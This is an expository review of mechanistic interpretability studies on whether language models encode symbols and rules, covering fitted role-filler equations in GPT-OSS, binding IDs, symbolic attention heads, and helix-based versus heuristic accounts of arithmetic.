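| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract *polite* as the object's adjective | −2, −1 | 0, 0 |
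| Add *polite* as the subject's adjective | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Total change | −2, −1 | 2, 1 |

W spreads this change over all 2,880 numbers in the model's vector. The edit does not refer to economists or tourists, and the same change of role should move *clever* or *famous* if either word's vector replaces the one for *polite*.

Other vectors need editing too, such as the one for "stopped". That word comes before the adjective in the sentence GPT-OSS read but after it in the sentence the researchers want, so its vector should gain *polite* as the subject's adjective. In every layer, McCoy and colleagues edit every vector that the equation predicts should differ. GPT-OSS should then answer "The polite economists stop the tourists".

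Moving adjectives in this way worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a relative clause, such as "who the doctor helped", worked 96 per cent of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase 89 per cent. Other edits changed a word or number without moving it. Replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8, for instance, should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this worked 98 per cent of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 attempts at each, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

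When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors and not those of later tokens, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less well. GPT-OSS appears to store a word's identity mostly at that word and to spread information about its position over the tokens that follow.

The edits might merely have changed word order, which would be less interesting than changing grammatical structure. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared sentences like these:

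- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving *popular* to the librarian shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth. But the librarian is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the other. If only word order mattered, the edit made for either sentence should work on the other.

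The right edits succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time, while edits borrowed from the other sentence succeeded at most 7 per cent. With relative clauses, the borrowed edits did better, reaching 61 per cent in one condition. So the edits depend on grammatical structure, but for some sentences they also seem to depend partly on word order.

Sutter and colleagues object that a flexible enough map can make almost any program fit. These edits are less open to that objection than swaps found by distributed alignment search, which trains its map to make the swaps succeed. DISCOVER uses only weighted sums once the fillers and roles are in place, and it fits its equation to the vectors alone, with no reward for successful edits, so the edits test what the equation predicts.

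### Pairs left out of the fitting

None of this rules out the possibility that the networks use a separate, unrelated vector for each pairing of a word and a role, since the equation can imitate such a code. To exclude this possibility, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation without certain pairs that the networks had seen in training, then tested it on inputs containing those pairs.

Their baseline is generous to the alternative. Suppose that the fitting examples never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, and the test list is A M C D Q W. Even if the equation had learned nothing general about places, someone might still put M, Q and W where they belong and know that A, C and D go somewhere in the three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to place them, and one is right. With n new pairs, the chance of success is 1/n!:

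| New pairs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

One new pair therefore proves nothing, since there is only one gap to fill. The informative tests are those with several.

The equation clearly outperformed this baseline for nearly all the list networks, for the full stops in all seven language models (though not always in their first layers) and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS. In runs that McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method, its accuracy with two new pairs was 94 per cent for syllogisms and about 100 per cent for code and the three language tasks.

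Arithmetic was the exception, at 43 per cent in the same runs, below the baseline of 50. The baseline is probably too low here as well, since swapping the two numbers in a multiplication doesn't change the answer. GPT-OSS might encode each number differently in each place, or the equation might have been fitted to too little data, because there are only ten digits and the researchers withheld three from each place. Edits to numbers worked very well, so the arithmetic results fit a separate code for each number in each place at least as well as they fit a general code.

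The method needed a penalty on large filler and role vectors to generalise. With five new pairs, its accuracy in three of the language models was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. This raises the question of whether the penalty created the structure that the test found.

McCoy and colleagues reply well to this by also testing the method on networks whose encoding they already knew. One network built its vectors from a TPR with random fillers and roles, and the other gave every filler-role pair its own random vector. They trained a decoder for each, and both networks could copy lists almost perfectly. DISCOVER fitted both networks when the test contained no new pairs. With new pairs, it succeeded on the TPR network but failed completely on the other. A search for structure needs this kind of check, and the result shows that the penalty can't produce success where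 every pair has an unrelated vector.

### Objections to the inference

The evidence that the equation fits these inputs is solid, but the implications for symbols are less clear, partly because people chose the roles. In arithmetic, a single role can mean "the second number, which is negative, in an expression that so far contains only a plus". The researchers' own program computed these labels, so some of the analysis was done before the fitting began.

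The fit is still nontrivial, because GPT-OSS never received the labels and its vectors had to match them. McCoy and colleagues say they supplied the roles on purpose. They wanted to learn how a model represents structure, so they picked tasks where the structure is fairly clear. They also point to Soulos and colleagues, whose method learned its own roles, though in a much smaller network.

A more serious difficulty is that a detailed set of roles can fit a network that uses simpler ones. If a network only counts places from the left, roles that count from both ends will still fit it perfectly, because the equation can give "second of three" and "second of four" the same vector. The winning scheme for the code task had 3,771 roles, and GPT-OSS may not use many of the distinctions among them. McCoy and colleagues accept this. Finding the model's actual roles would require removing distinctions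 until accuracy fell, which they didn't attempt because they claim only that some TPR fits.

Extra roles don't fully explain why some schemes perform better than others. In the code task, a scheme with 99 task-specific roles slightly outperformed one with 1,329 roles based on word order. In the syllogisms, the best scheme had fewer roles than the second-best.

The equation is also very general. Researchers have proposed several other ways to bind fillers to roles in vectors, such as *holographic reduced representations*, which keep each bound pair the same length as the vectors that went into it. All the major schemes are special cases of a TPR followed by weighted sums, so a good fit can't show which one a network uses. McCoy and colleagues don't see this as a problem, since they are defending the claim these schemes share, that the code multiplies fillers by roles and adds the results.

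But even the multiplication of fillers by roles isn't always established. When a vector holds a single pair, a network could add the filler to the role instead. The equation can reproduce this addition if every filler and role has an extra number fixed at 1, because the grid then contains the plain filler and the plain role alongside their products. Addition fails when one vector has to hold several pairs, because *spy* + subject + *poet* + object gives the same total whether the spy or the poet is the subject. The evidence for something more than addition is therefore strongest at the full stop and in the GPT-OSS vectors that combine many words.

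The scope is also narrow. The full analysis covers one model, partly because it took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The inputs came from templates, and in most tasks a short program could produce every answer. Zhang and McCoy fitted the same equation to other models, but they also used sentences from a template. The equation might fit ordinary text, with its idioms and unfinished constructions, much less well.

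The withheld pairs also leave open whether the language model would encode new pairs systematically, because they were new to the equation but not to the model. Networks often make mistakes when a word that appeared only as a subject in training, such as *hedgehog*, appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a network a systematic code for the combinations in its training data without guaranteeing one for other combinations. If so, the process that produces the code may not itself be systematic.

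DISCOVER doesn't examine that process. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. They don't claim that a transformer calculates a tensor product, and they leave the question of how later layers use the code to future work. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a symbol system to represent its data explicitly but allowed its rules to be implicit. By that standard, these experiments have found good candidates for the data but reveal much less about the operations.

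### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied one of those operations, finding the right item to answer a question, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The model can't have memorised where Bob lives, so it has to record in its activations that Bob goes with Thailand.

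Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a *binding ID*. It adds one vector to Alice and a matching one to France, then does the same for Bob and Thailand with a different tag. In symbols, with *k* for the number of the pair:

person vector = f(person) + b(k)

country vector = g(country) + c(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

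If this is right, exchanging the tags should exchange the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then added the difference to one country and subtracted it from the other, and did the same for the people. These are the results for a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters, as accuracy on the original pairing:

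| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. Exchanging either set of tags alone makes the answers wrong, but exchanging both restores them, as expected if the answers depend only on whether the tags match. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 97 per cent or higher.

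The tags are not just word positions. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information so that Alice and Bob appeared to have swapped places, and the model's answers hardly changed. When they moved the countries, the model became slightly more likely to name whichever country came later, regardless of which person that country belonged to.

A binding ID behaves much like a variable, because the same vector works for any person or country and binding IDs from one task also work in others. Unlike a grammatical role, it records only that two items belong together, not how they are related. Simply adding the binding ID to each item's vector is enough here, because each person and country has its own vector and no single vector has to keep two pairs separate.

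In other respects, the tags are unlike classical symbols. Weighted mixtures of tags also work as tags, and the closer two tags are, the less reliably the model distinguishes them. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, but on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism, which they call "direct binding".

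### More than one way to find the answer

Models may also have several ways to retrieve an item within a single task. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, describe the usual view as *positional*, meaning that the model identifies which pair the question concerns, such as the second, then retrieves the answer from that pair. This view is compatible with binding IDs that don't depend on word position, because an ID could mean "second pair" when the model creates it and then stay with the vector if someone moves the vector.

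They propose two alternatives. In a *lexical* mechanism, the model looks for the pair that contains the name in the question. In a *reflexive* mechanism, it uses a pointer to the answer itself. An earlier step must already have found this pointer, and it works only if the answer appears in the text.

Each mechanism is a small program with one variable, so swapping that variable between two texts can reveal which one is at work. In this made-up example, the original text pairs Ann with pie, Bob with tea, Tim with jam and Sue with rice, and the question is what Ann loves. The other text pairs Ann with jam, Tim with rice, Bob with pie and Sue with tea, and asks about Tim. A researcher copies the variable from the second text into the first:

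| What the copied numbers hold | Value | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pair | second | tea |
| Name in the question | Tim | jam |
| The answer itself | rice | rice |
| Nothing that the model uses | | pie |

If a model mixes these mechanisms, as the paper's title indicates, the same kind of swap could produce different answers in different texts. A researcher who considered only the positional program would count "jam" and "rice" as failed edits, although each is what another program predicts.

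## Rules over variables or collections of special cases

A model that finds the right pair in a text and copies the answer from it performs a fairly simple operation. Adding two numbers or turning an adjective into a noun requires an answer that may not be in the text. A network could produce such answers by applying one operation to whatever fills a variable, or by combining many narrower responses that each suit some of the cases and together look like a rule. Researchers have found evidence of both, sometimes in the same model.

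### A pattern inferred from two examples

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for an operation over variables in Llama3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had two complete groups of three words, which followed either the pattern ABA or the pattern ABB, and a third group with its last word missing. For example:

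- lamp, fork, lamp
- river, nine, river
- glove, peach, ?

The answer is *glove*. If the first two groups had been "lamp, fork, fork" and "river, nine, nine", it would have been *peach*. The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. The model answered correctly 95 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do this in turn:

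1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, work at the last word of each complete group. They find the earlier word that matches it and copy that word's place in the group instead of the word itself. At the second "lamp" they produce something like "first", which is what the letter A stands for.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last word of each complete group and predict that the missing word is also an A.
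3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the A of the unfinished group and copy the word there, *glove*.

These steps, which developed through training, are nearly the same as those in the toy program compiled into a transformer, where a variable called "source" stored the position of a matching symbol.

The main evidence comes from copying activations between two prompts. Only one complete group is shown here:

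| | Complete group | Unfinished group | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that receives the activations | lamp, fork, lamp | glove, peach | glove |
| Prompt that supplies them | fork, lamp, lamp | peach, glove | glove |
| Expected result if they encode the role | | | peach |

Both prompts have the same answer, so if the copied activations encode only the word *glove*, the answer should stay the same. If they encode the role B, the model should predict *peach*, the second word of the unfinished group, which is wrong for both prompts. Yang and colleagues found this effect in the early layers at the last word of each complete group, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same pattern but the last two words swapped. The copied activations then changed which word the model predicted, and the effect appeared in later layers.

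Two other analyses are consistent with this account. In the first, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third word of a group to the first in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts, and the other heads also attended where the account predicts. The second compared heads' outputs across prompts in which the same words appeared in different roles. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the role was the same, while those of the retrieval heads were similar when the word was the same.

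Switching off the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. In the control experiment, this happened only after nearly all the heads were switched off. But the control switched off heads from the same layers that had the lowest scores in the copying experiment, so it was bound to do less damage. Switching off random heads would have been a tougher comparison.

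These results favour the implementational reading. The model seems to have a variable, an operation that predicts the variable's next value, and a way to look up the word that value stands for. An eliminativist could reply that two patterns are too few to show this. The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that other researchers had found to produce *function vectors*, which summarise the task in a prompt. Their output might therefore mean "repeat the first word" rather than "the next symbol is A", and ABA and ABB alone can't distinguish the two. Longer patterns, in which A and B recur in several places, could.

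The outputs of the first two kinds of head also contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably only approximates the three-step program, which is what a limitivist would expect.

### What the training data has to contain

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks from scratch to find out why such heads develop. Most used the GPT-2 Small architecture, with about 90 million parameters. The task was similar, but it had one complete group instead of two and used arbitrary tokens in place of words.

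Their main measure is based on a single edit. At the third word of the complete group, they averaged the network's vectors over 1,000 ABA prompts, and then over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. The words cancel out, so the difference between the averages should represent only the pattern. To make the network treat an ABA prompt as ABB, they changed the vector at that word in every layer:

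h_new = h − e_A + e_B

Here e_A and e_B are the two averages. After this edit, the network should answer *peach* when given "lamp, fork, lamp, glove, peach". The *flip rate* is the proportion of test prompts for which the edited network gives exactly the answer the other pattern requires. A high flip rate means the same change works whatever the words are, as it should if the network has a variable for the pattern. Unlike distributed alignment search, this method doesn't train a map to make the edits succeed.

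The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data was:

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Size of vocabulary, with two patterns | 0% for 50 words, 5% for 100 | Close to 100% from 500 words up |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 5% for 2 patterns | 95% for 10 patterns |
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% for 200 | 100% from 100,000 up |
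| Share of words tied to one role | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

For the last comparison, Li and Webb restricted each word to one role in training, either A or B. The network can then recognise an ABA prompt by checking whether the third word is one of the A words, without comparing that word with the other two.

Even then, accuracy on new prompts with the same restrictions stayed close to perfect, while the flip rate fell almost to zero. So networks with nearly the same accuracy were computing their answers in different ways, which shows that a network's answers can fit a rule without the network using that rule to compute them.

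The 98 per cent figure seems inconsistent with the vocabulary experiment, in which networks with a 100-word vocabulary had a flip rate of only 5 per cent. The training curves for the present experiment also come from networks with a 100-word vocabulary. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but longer training might account for it, since the flip rate of networks with small vocabularies eventually rose sharply when Li and Webb kept training them long after they had learned the task.

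A low flip rate could also mean that the edit missed a variable, but a behavioural test suggests otherwise. Li and Webb gave the networks prompts in which the A words and B words had swapped roles. With 100 words, networks trained with every word tied to a role failed this test, as would be expected if they relied on the identity of the words.

Network size also mattered and, surprisingly, the smaller network had the higher flip rate. On the 50-word task, the standard network had a flip rate of 0 per cent when it first became accurate, while a network with only half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96 per cent at that stage. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for a solution based on word statistics.

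These results make it hard to describe a whole type of network as either eliminative or implementational. The same design could be closer to either description depending on its training data. With a small vocabulary, it could even move from one to the other during training.

### What "symbolic" means here

Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds of head found in Llama3-70B. They appear to have applied the pattern by a rotation. To take a simplified version, suppose that the network stores *glove* in one block of numbers, *peach* in another, and produces its output from the second block. For an ABB prompt, it can leave the blocks alone. For an ABA prompt, it can make a quarter turn:

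(x, y) → (−y, x)

The second block now holds x, which is *glove*. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the heads, because it comes from probes and the path the network's states follow through the layers, not from editing the rotation.

Li and Webb also trained plain MLPs, which have no attention and received all the words at once, on a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The more surprising result was that all five reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. Tying words to roles lowered the MLPs' flip rate much as it did the transformers'. The clearest difference was in training speed. The MLP took about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy, and the transformer took about 20,000. On a second task, matching people with their attributes, both designs also passed a similar test for binding IDs.

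If "symbolic" refers to the three kinds of head in Llama3-70B, then these MLPs aren't symbolic. Li and Webb call the mechanisms symbolic on more general grounds. The flip rate shows that the network has a state for the pattern, that this state doesn't depend on the words, and that the answer depends on it. The state is a variable, but it has only two values, and in principle it could switch between two stored lists, one for each pattern.

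Another result makes it less likely that the MLPs relied on stored lists. With 10,000 words, they answered perfectly when words exchanged roles, even if every word had been tied to one role in training. Words that had only been the first word of an unfinished group now appeared as the second. The MLP has separate weights for each place, so a list for the second place would not have included those words.

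The MLP may have succeeded, despite what Marcus's argument might seem to predict, because it represents each word with 64 numbers, and the 5,000 words that appeared in the second place probably covered the whole range of those numbers. An unfamiliar word would then still be inside the training space. With 100 words, only 50 would have appeared in that place, too few to cover 64 dimensions. In that case, accuracy on exchanged roles did fall as more words were tied to roles.

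An implementationalist can welcome the MLPs, because Fodor and Pylyshyn said that the same symbolic process could run on different hardware. But Marcus also required the network's intermediate states to correspond to those of the symbolic procedure. Li and Webb say it is still unknown how the MLPs carry out the task, so it is not yet clear whether the MLPs meet that standard. Until it is, an eliminativist could reasonably object that "symbolic" mostly describes these networks' behavior.

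### Variables in small programs

The patterns ABA and ABB need only one step of look-up. In 2025 Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière studied a task with several steps, using a transformer that they trained from scratch on short programs. Each program assigned numbers to some variables and set others equal to earlier variables. A simplified program might be:

- a = 5
- b = 2
- c = a
- d = b
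- e = c

To find the value of *e*, the network has to go from *e* to *c*, then to *a*, and then to 5. Finding a value in these programs needed up to four such steps, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains, like the one from *d* to *b* here.

The network went through three phases. At first it predicted numbers at random. It then favoured assignments near the start of the program, a shortcut that would give the right answer for *e* in this example but the wrong one for *d*. Finally, it learned to follow the chains. Interventions indicated that it used the residual stream as a memory and that particular attention heads moved information between positions.

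This is good evidence for the implementational reading, since following a chain means repeating the same operation on the result of the last step. But the network was trained only on these programs, and a shortcut couldn't solve them all. A model trained on ordinary text may encounter so few long chains that the shortcut is good enough. An eliminativist could also point out that the network used a shortcut first, and learned the general method only when training continued to penalise its mistakes.

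### Adding with dials

Arithmetic has exact rules, and people usually follow them with a familiar procedure. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and then add the tens. A network that worked this way would need an internal state that represents the carried 1. The evidence so far suggests that some language models add numbers quite differently.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent.

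They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles, like hands on a set of dials. For a number *a*, the vector is approximately a weighted combination of these nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is how far one can count before the hand returns to its starting point. On the dial for 10, the hand is in the same place for 6, 36 and 96, so its position gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix, because a circle combined with a line makes a spiral.

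To add two numbers, the model can turn each hand by both amounts. This is the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had proposed for small networks. For 36 + 59, it works like this:

| Dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

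There is no carrying. The dial for 100 accounts for the tens, and the line can help to distinguish 95 from 195.

The model has cosines and sines rather than angles, so it can't just add them. It could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On the dial for 10, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which is about −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the models do something like this, but they couldn't isolate the step.

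In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices that represent the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find how the MLPs combine the two helices. When they replaced GPT-J's vector for the first number with one calculated from the nine values that describe its helix, the new vector had up to 86 per cent of the effect of the real one.

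They also tested the method on numbers they had left out when fitting the helix, and it still worked. It failed when they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so the equation is not so flexible that it fits any order.

GPT-J's mistakes provide more support. Suppose that each dial favours answers close to its reading, and measure this by the cosine of the angle between them. With equal weight for each dial, the scores would be:

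| Answer | Dial 2 | Dial 5 | Dial 10 | Dial 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The closest alternatives to 95 are the numbers ten away, rather than its neighbours. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 45.7 per cent of the time and ten too high 27.9 per cent. Failing to carry would also make an answer ten too low, but these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

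The Clock algorithm fits the revisionist reading well. It has variables for the two numbers and their sum, and it treats every pair of numbers the same way, but its basic operation is a rotation. An implementationalist could correctly answer that an unfamiliar algorithm is still an algorithm. There is more doubt about its scope, because GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, and the helix worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark may therefore have found a rule that applies only to small numbers.

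### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They studied some of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, but focused on individual MLP units. They argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than on a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

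The main example is 226 − 68 in Llama3-8B. One unit responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Other units respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single unit identifies 158 as the answer, but enough of them raise its probability to make it the model's output.

About 200 units in each of the model's middle and later layers were enough to account for most of its performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these units to at least one kind of heuristic. When they switched off all the units matched to one kind, accuracy on the problems that heuristic should affect fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less on average. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 units per layer, chosen for each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

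The 91 per cent figure depends on a loose criterion, because a unit only had to overlap with a heuristic by more than 60 per cent. The researchers also chose the kinds of heuristic themselves after looking at what the units did. But the results of the targeted damage are good evidence that the categories capture something the model uses.

This favours the eliminative reading. Addition describes the model's answers, but many units produce them, each correct for only part of the problem. An implementationalist could fairly reply that "if the result is between 150 and 180, favour those answers" is itself a rule with a condition and an action, but it is not the rule of subtraction, and the rules apply in no fixed order.

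Larger models can also compute a sum by combining partial answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to find that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but it ended in 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column. The result of suppressing the features for 9 fit this pattern less well. The model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give an answer ending in 2.

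The path for the last digit includes what is effectively a small table of special cases, such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5". Mathematically, an intermediate step like this helps because a single unit that adds separate contributions from two numbers and turns on above some threshold can't detect that a sum is exactly 5, while several units together can. The single unit's total for 1 + 4 plus its total for 2 + 3 equals its total for 1 + 3 plus its total for 2 + 4. If it turns on for both sums that make 5, it must also turn on for at least one of the others, which make 4 and 6.

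The model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 when the addition is only implicit, for example when it predicts a year in a journal reference. So the table is more than a set of memorised sums. Each entry covers one pair of digits, but it works for any numbers ending in those digits, across very different kinds of text.

### Do the accounts of arithmetic conflict?

The two accounts of GPT-J are more compatible than their titles suggest, because Kantamneni and Tegmark largely describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues largely describe the units that use those representations. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 is what Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic, and it could get that information from the part of the helix that repeats every 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled 4,587 of GPT-J's units as responding to positions on the helix, replacing the units'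 real values with the modelled ones kept about 75 per cent of the performance.

The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts differ on whether the model computes the sum before it chooses an answer. On the Clock account, GPT-J represents the sum by about layer 18, and the later units all depend on that representation. With only a bag of heuristics, each unit could support its own set of answers without any shared representation of the sum. GPT-J's final-token vectors closely match a helix for the sum, and replacing them with the fitted helix moves the model towards the right answer. Both results favour the Clock account for GPT-J.

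The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, although it is the most accurate of the three models. The helix for the sum had less effect in it, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model probably uses other methods as well. A direct test would replace only the state for the sum, for example changing 95 to 62, and check whether all the later heuristics switch to supporting 62. If some still supported 95, they would have to be getting their information from elsewhere.

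How these models tokenize numbers may also affect the result. They treat a number such as 226 as a single token, while the method taught in schools works on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one token for each digit might work differently.

Specialised training could also matter. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out which algorithms it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction, which is easier to explain if those parts carry out reusable steps than if they store particular sums.

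### Turning adjectives into nouns

The 1986 past-tense network started a dispute over whether a regular pattern in language needs a rule. In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked a similar question about how GPT-J forms nouns from adjectives. English mostly uses two endings for this, *-ity* and *-ness*. Adjectives ending in *-able* usually take *-ity*, as in *availability*, and those ending in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*. Other groups are less predictable. *Generous* becomes *generosity*, but *serious* usually becomes *seriousness*.

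Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-J invented adjectives and compared its preferences with those of two simpler models. One learned rules from the endings of known words. The other compared each new adjective with stored examples, giving more weight to similar ones. Both models explained GPT-J's preferences well for the regular groups of adjectives, but the analogical model did much better for the unpredictable groups.

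They also found that GPT-J's preferences for real words depended on how often those words occurred in its training data, even in the regular groups. Analogy from stored examples explains this, but a rule that applies to every adjective ending in *-able* does not.

This is evidence for the eliminative reading, and it comes from one of the models that seem to add numbers using rotations. A single model may therefore use something close to a rule for one task and remembered cases for another.

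A defender of rules could reply that the unpredictable adjectives are not the best place to look for a rule, since Pinker and Prince already accepted that unpredictable families of words depend on memory and similarity. A second reply is that GPT-J may store frequent nouns as well as having a rule for making new ones, in which case the stored forms could explain why frequency matters. This second reply is harder to test from the model's behavior, because a rule assisted by memory can produce much the same preferences as memory alone.

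The experiment measured only GPT-J's outputs, so it doesn't show how the model gets from an adjective to its ending. Researchers could look for an internal state that represents the choice between *-ity* and *-ness*, and change it as Li and Webb changed the pattern. If the same edit worked for every adjective ending in *-able*, including invented ones, GPT-J would have something like a variable there, despite the effects of frequency. If the edit worked only for adjectives similar to those used to calculate it, the analogical account would be much more convincing.

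## What departures from exact rules show

Searches for rule-like structure in language models have mostly found structure that only partly fits exact rules. GPT-J's choice between *-ity* and *-ness* follows the ending of the adjective, but it also depends on how common the noun is. In GPT-OSS, about one in ten edits to fitted constituents failed. Implementationalists and revisionists can agree about what fits the rules, but they disagree about the departures.

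### Three explanations of the remainder

An implementationalist can attribute the remainder to noise that occasionally disrupts a step of an exact symbol system. A revisionist can say that researchers have looked for the wrong symbols, or for only some of the right ones, and that a better set would fit more closely. Or the network may compute partly with graded quantities that no set of discrete symbols captures, and perform better because of them. Limitivists can accept this, and so can eliminativists if the graded part accounts for most of the computation.

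These explanations predict roughly the following:

| Explanation | Inputs most likely to fail | Typical wrong answer | Effect of removing the unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in an exact system | Those with many items to store at once | A word whose vector overlaps with the right one | Performance stays the same or improves |
| Wrong or incomplete symbols | Particular constructions | The answer that a different set of roles would give | Those constructions suffer until researchers correct the roles |
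| Useful graded computation | Unlikely or unfamiliar content | A more plausible or more common alternative | Tasks that depend on plausibility or familiarity suffer |

The wrong answers are less informative than they appear in the table. Words with related meanings tend to have overlapping vectors, so noise could also replace a word with a plausible alternative. Chater and Oaksford's damaged memory, for example, produces *apricot* in place of another fruit. The table's last column describes a better test, but it requires an experiment inside the network.

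It is hard to tell these explanations apart just from how well an equation fits. McCoy and colleagues tried six role schemes on networks that sort letters into alphabetical order. The best scheme preserved about 98 per cent of the outputs for two of the four network designs, 94 per cent for another and only 87 per cent for the standard transformer. They suggest that the networks may have only a rough version of role-filler structure, or may use exact roles that nobody tried, which combine a letter's place in the list, its place in the alphabet and its neighbours.

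Researchers could fit that combined scheme. It would have many roles, so a better score on the pairings used in the fitting would prove little. If it also closed the gap on pairings left out of the fitting, the original hypothesis was probably incomplete.

Mixed roles may explain some of the failures in GPT-OSS too. Edits designed for one sentence structure sometimes worked on another with the same word order, especially in sentences with relative clauses. A model that used both grammatical position and word order would produce this result, even if it used both exactly.

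### A decoder that preferred the approximation

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, the view that networks implement symbol systems only approximately. Their main argument rests on one of the decoders that rebuild a sentence from the vector at its full stop, trained on 200,000 sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". The decoder rebuilt 71 per cent of new sentences exactly from vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96 per cent from vectors produced by the fitted equation, although it was trained only on real vectors.

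McCoy and colleagues reason that the decoder could decode the fitted vectors only because it had learned to rely on a structure they share with the real vectors. Since the decoder did better on the fitted vectors, McCoy and colleagues infer that these have the structure in a cleaner form and that the real vectors have it only approximately.

The claim that both kinds of vector share a structure is convincing. It is less clear how inexact the real vectors are, partly because one wrong word makes a whole sentence count as wrong. If a sentence has eight words that could be wrong, and errors occur independently, then getting 71 per cent of sentences right corresponds to getting about 96 per cent of words right. On the same assumptions, the fitted vectors would get about 99.5 per cent of words right.

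A fixed error rate for each word can't fully explain the mistakes. At 4 per cent a word, about one in eight of the simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", should have contained an error, but the decoders for those sentences made none. Errors therefore seem to grow with the amount the vector has to hold or with the variety of the sentences, as interference would predict.

A more serious problem with inferring an approximate code from cleaner vectors is that researchers calculate a fitted vector from the true sentence, so it includes every word, even one that the model's own vector has lost. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that a fitted vector may contain information the model's own lacks.

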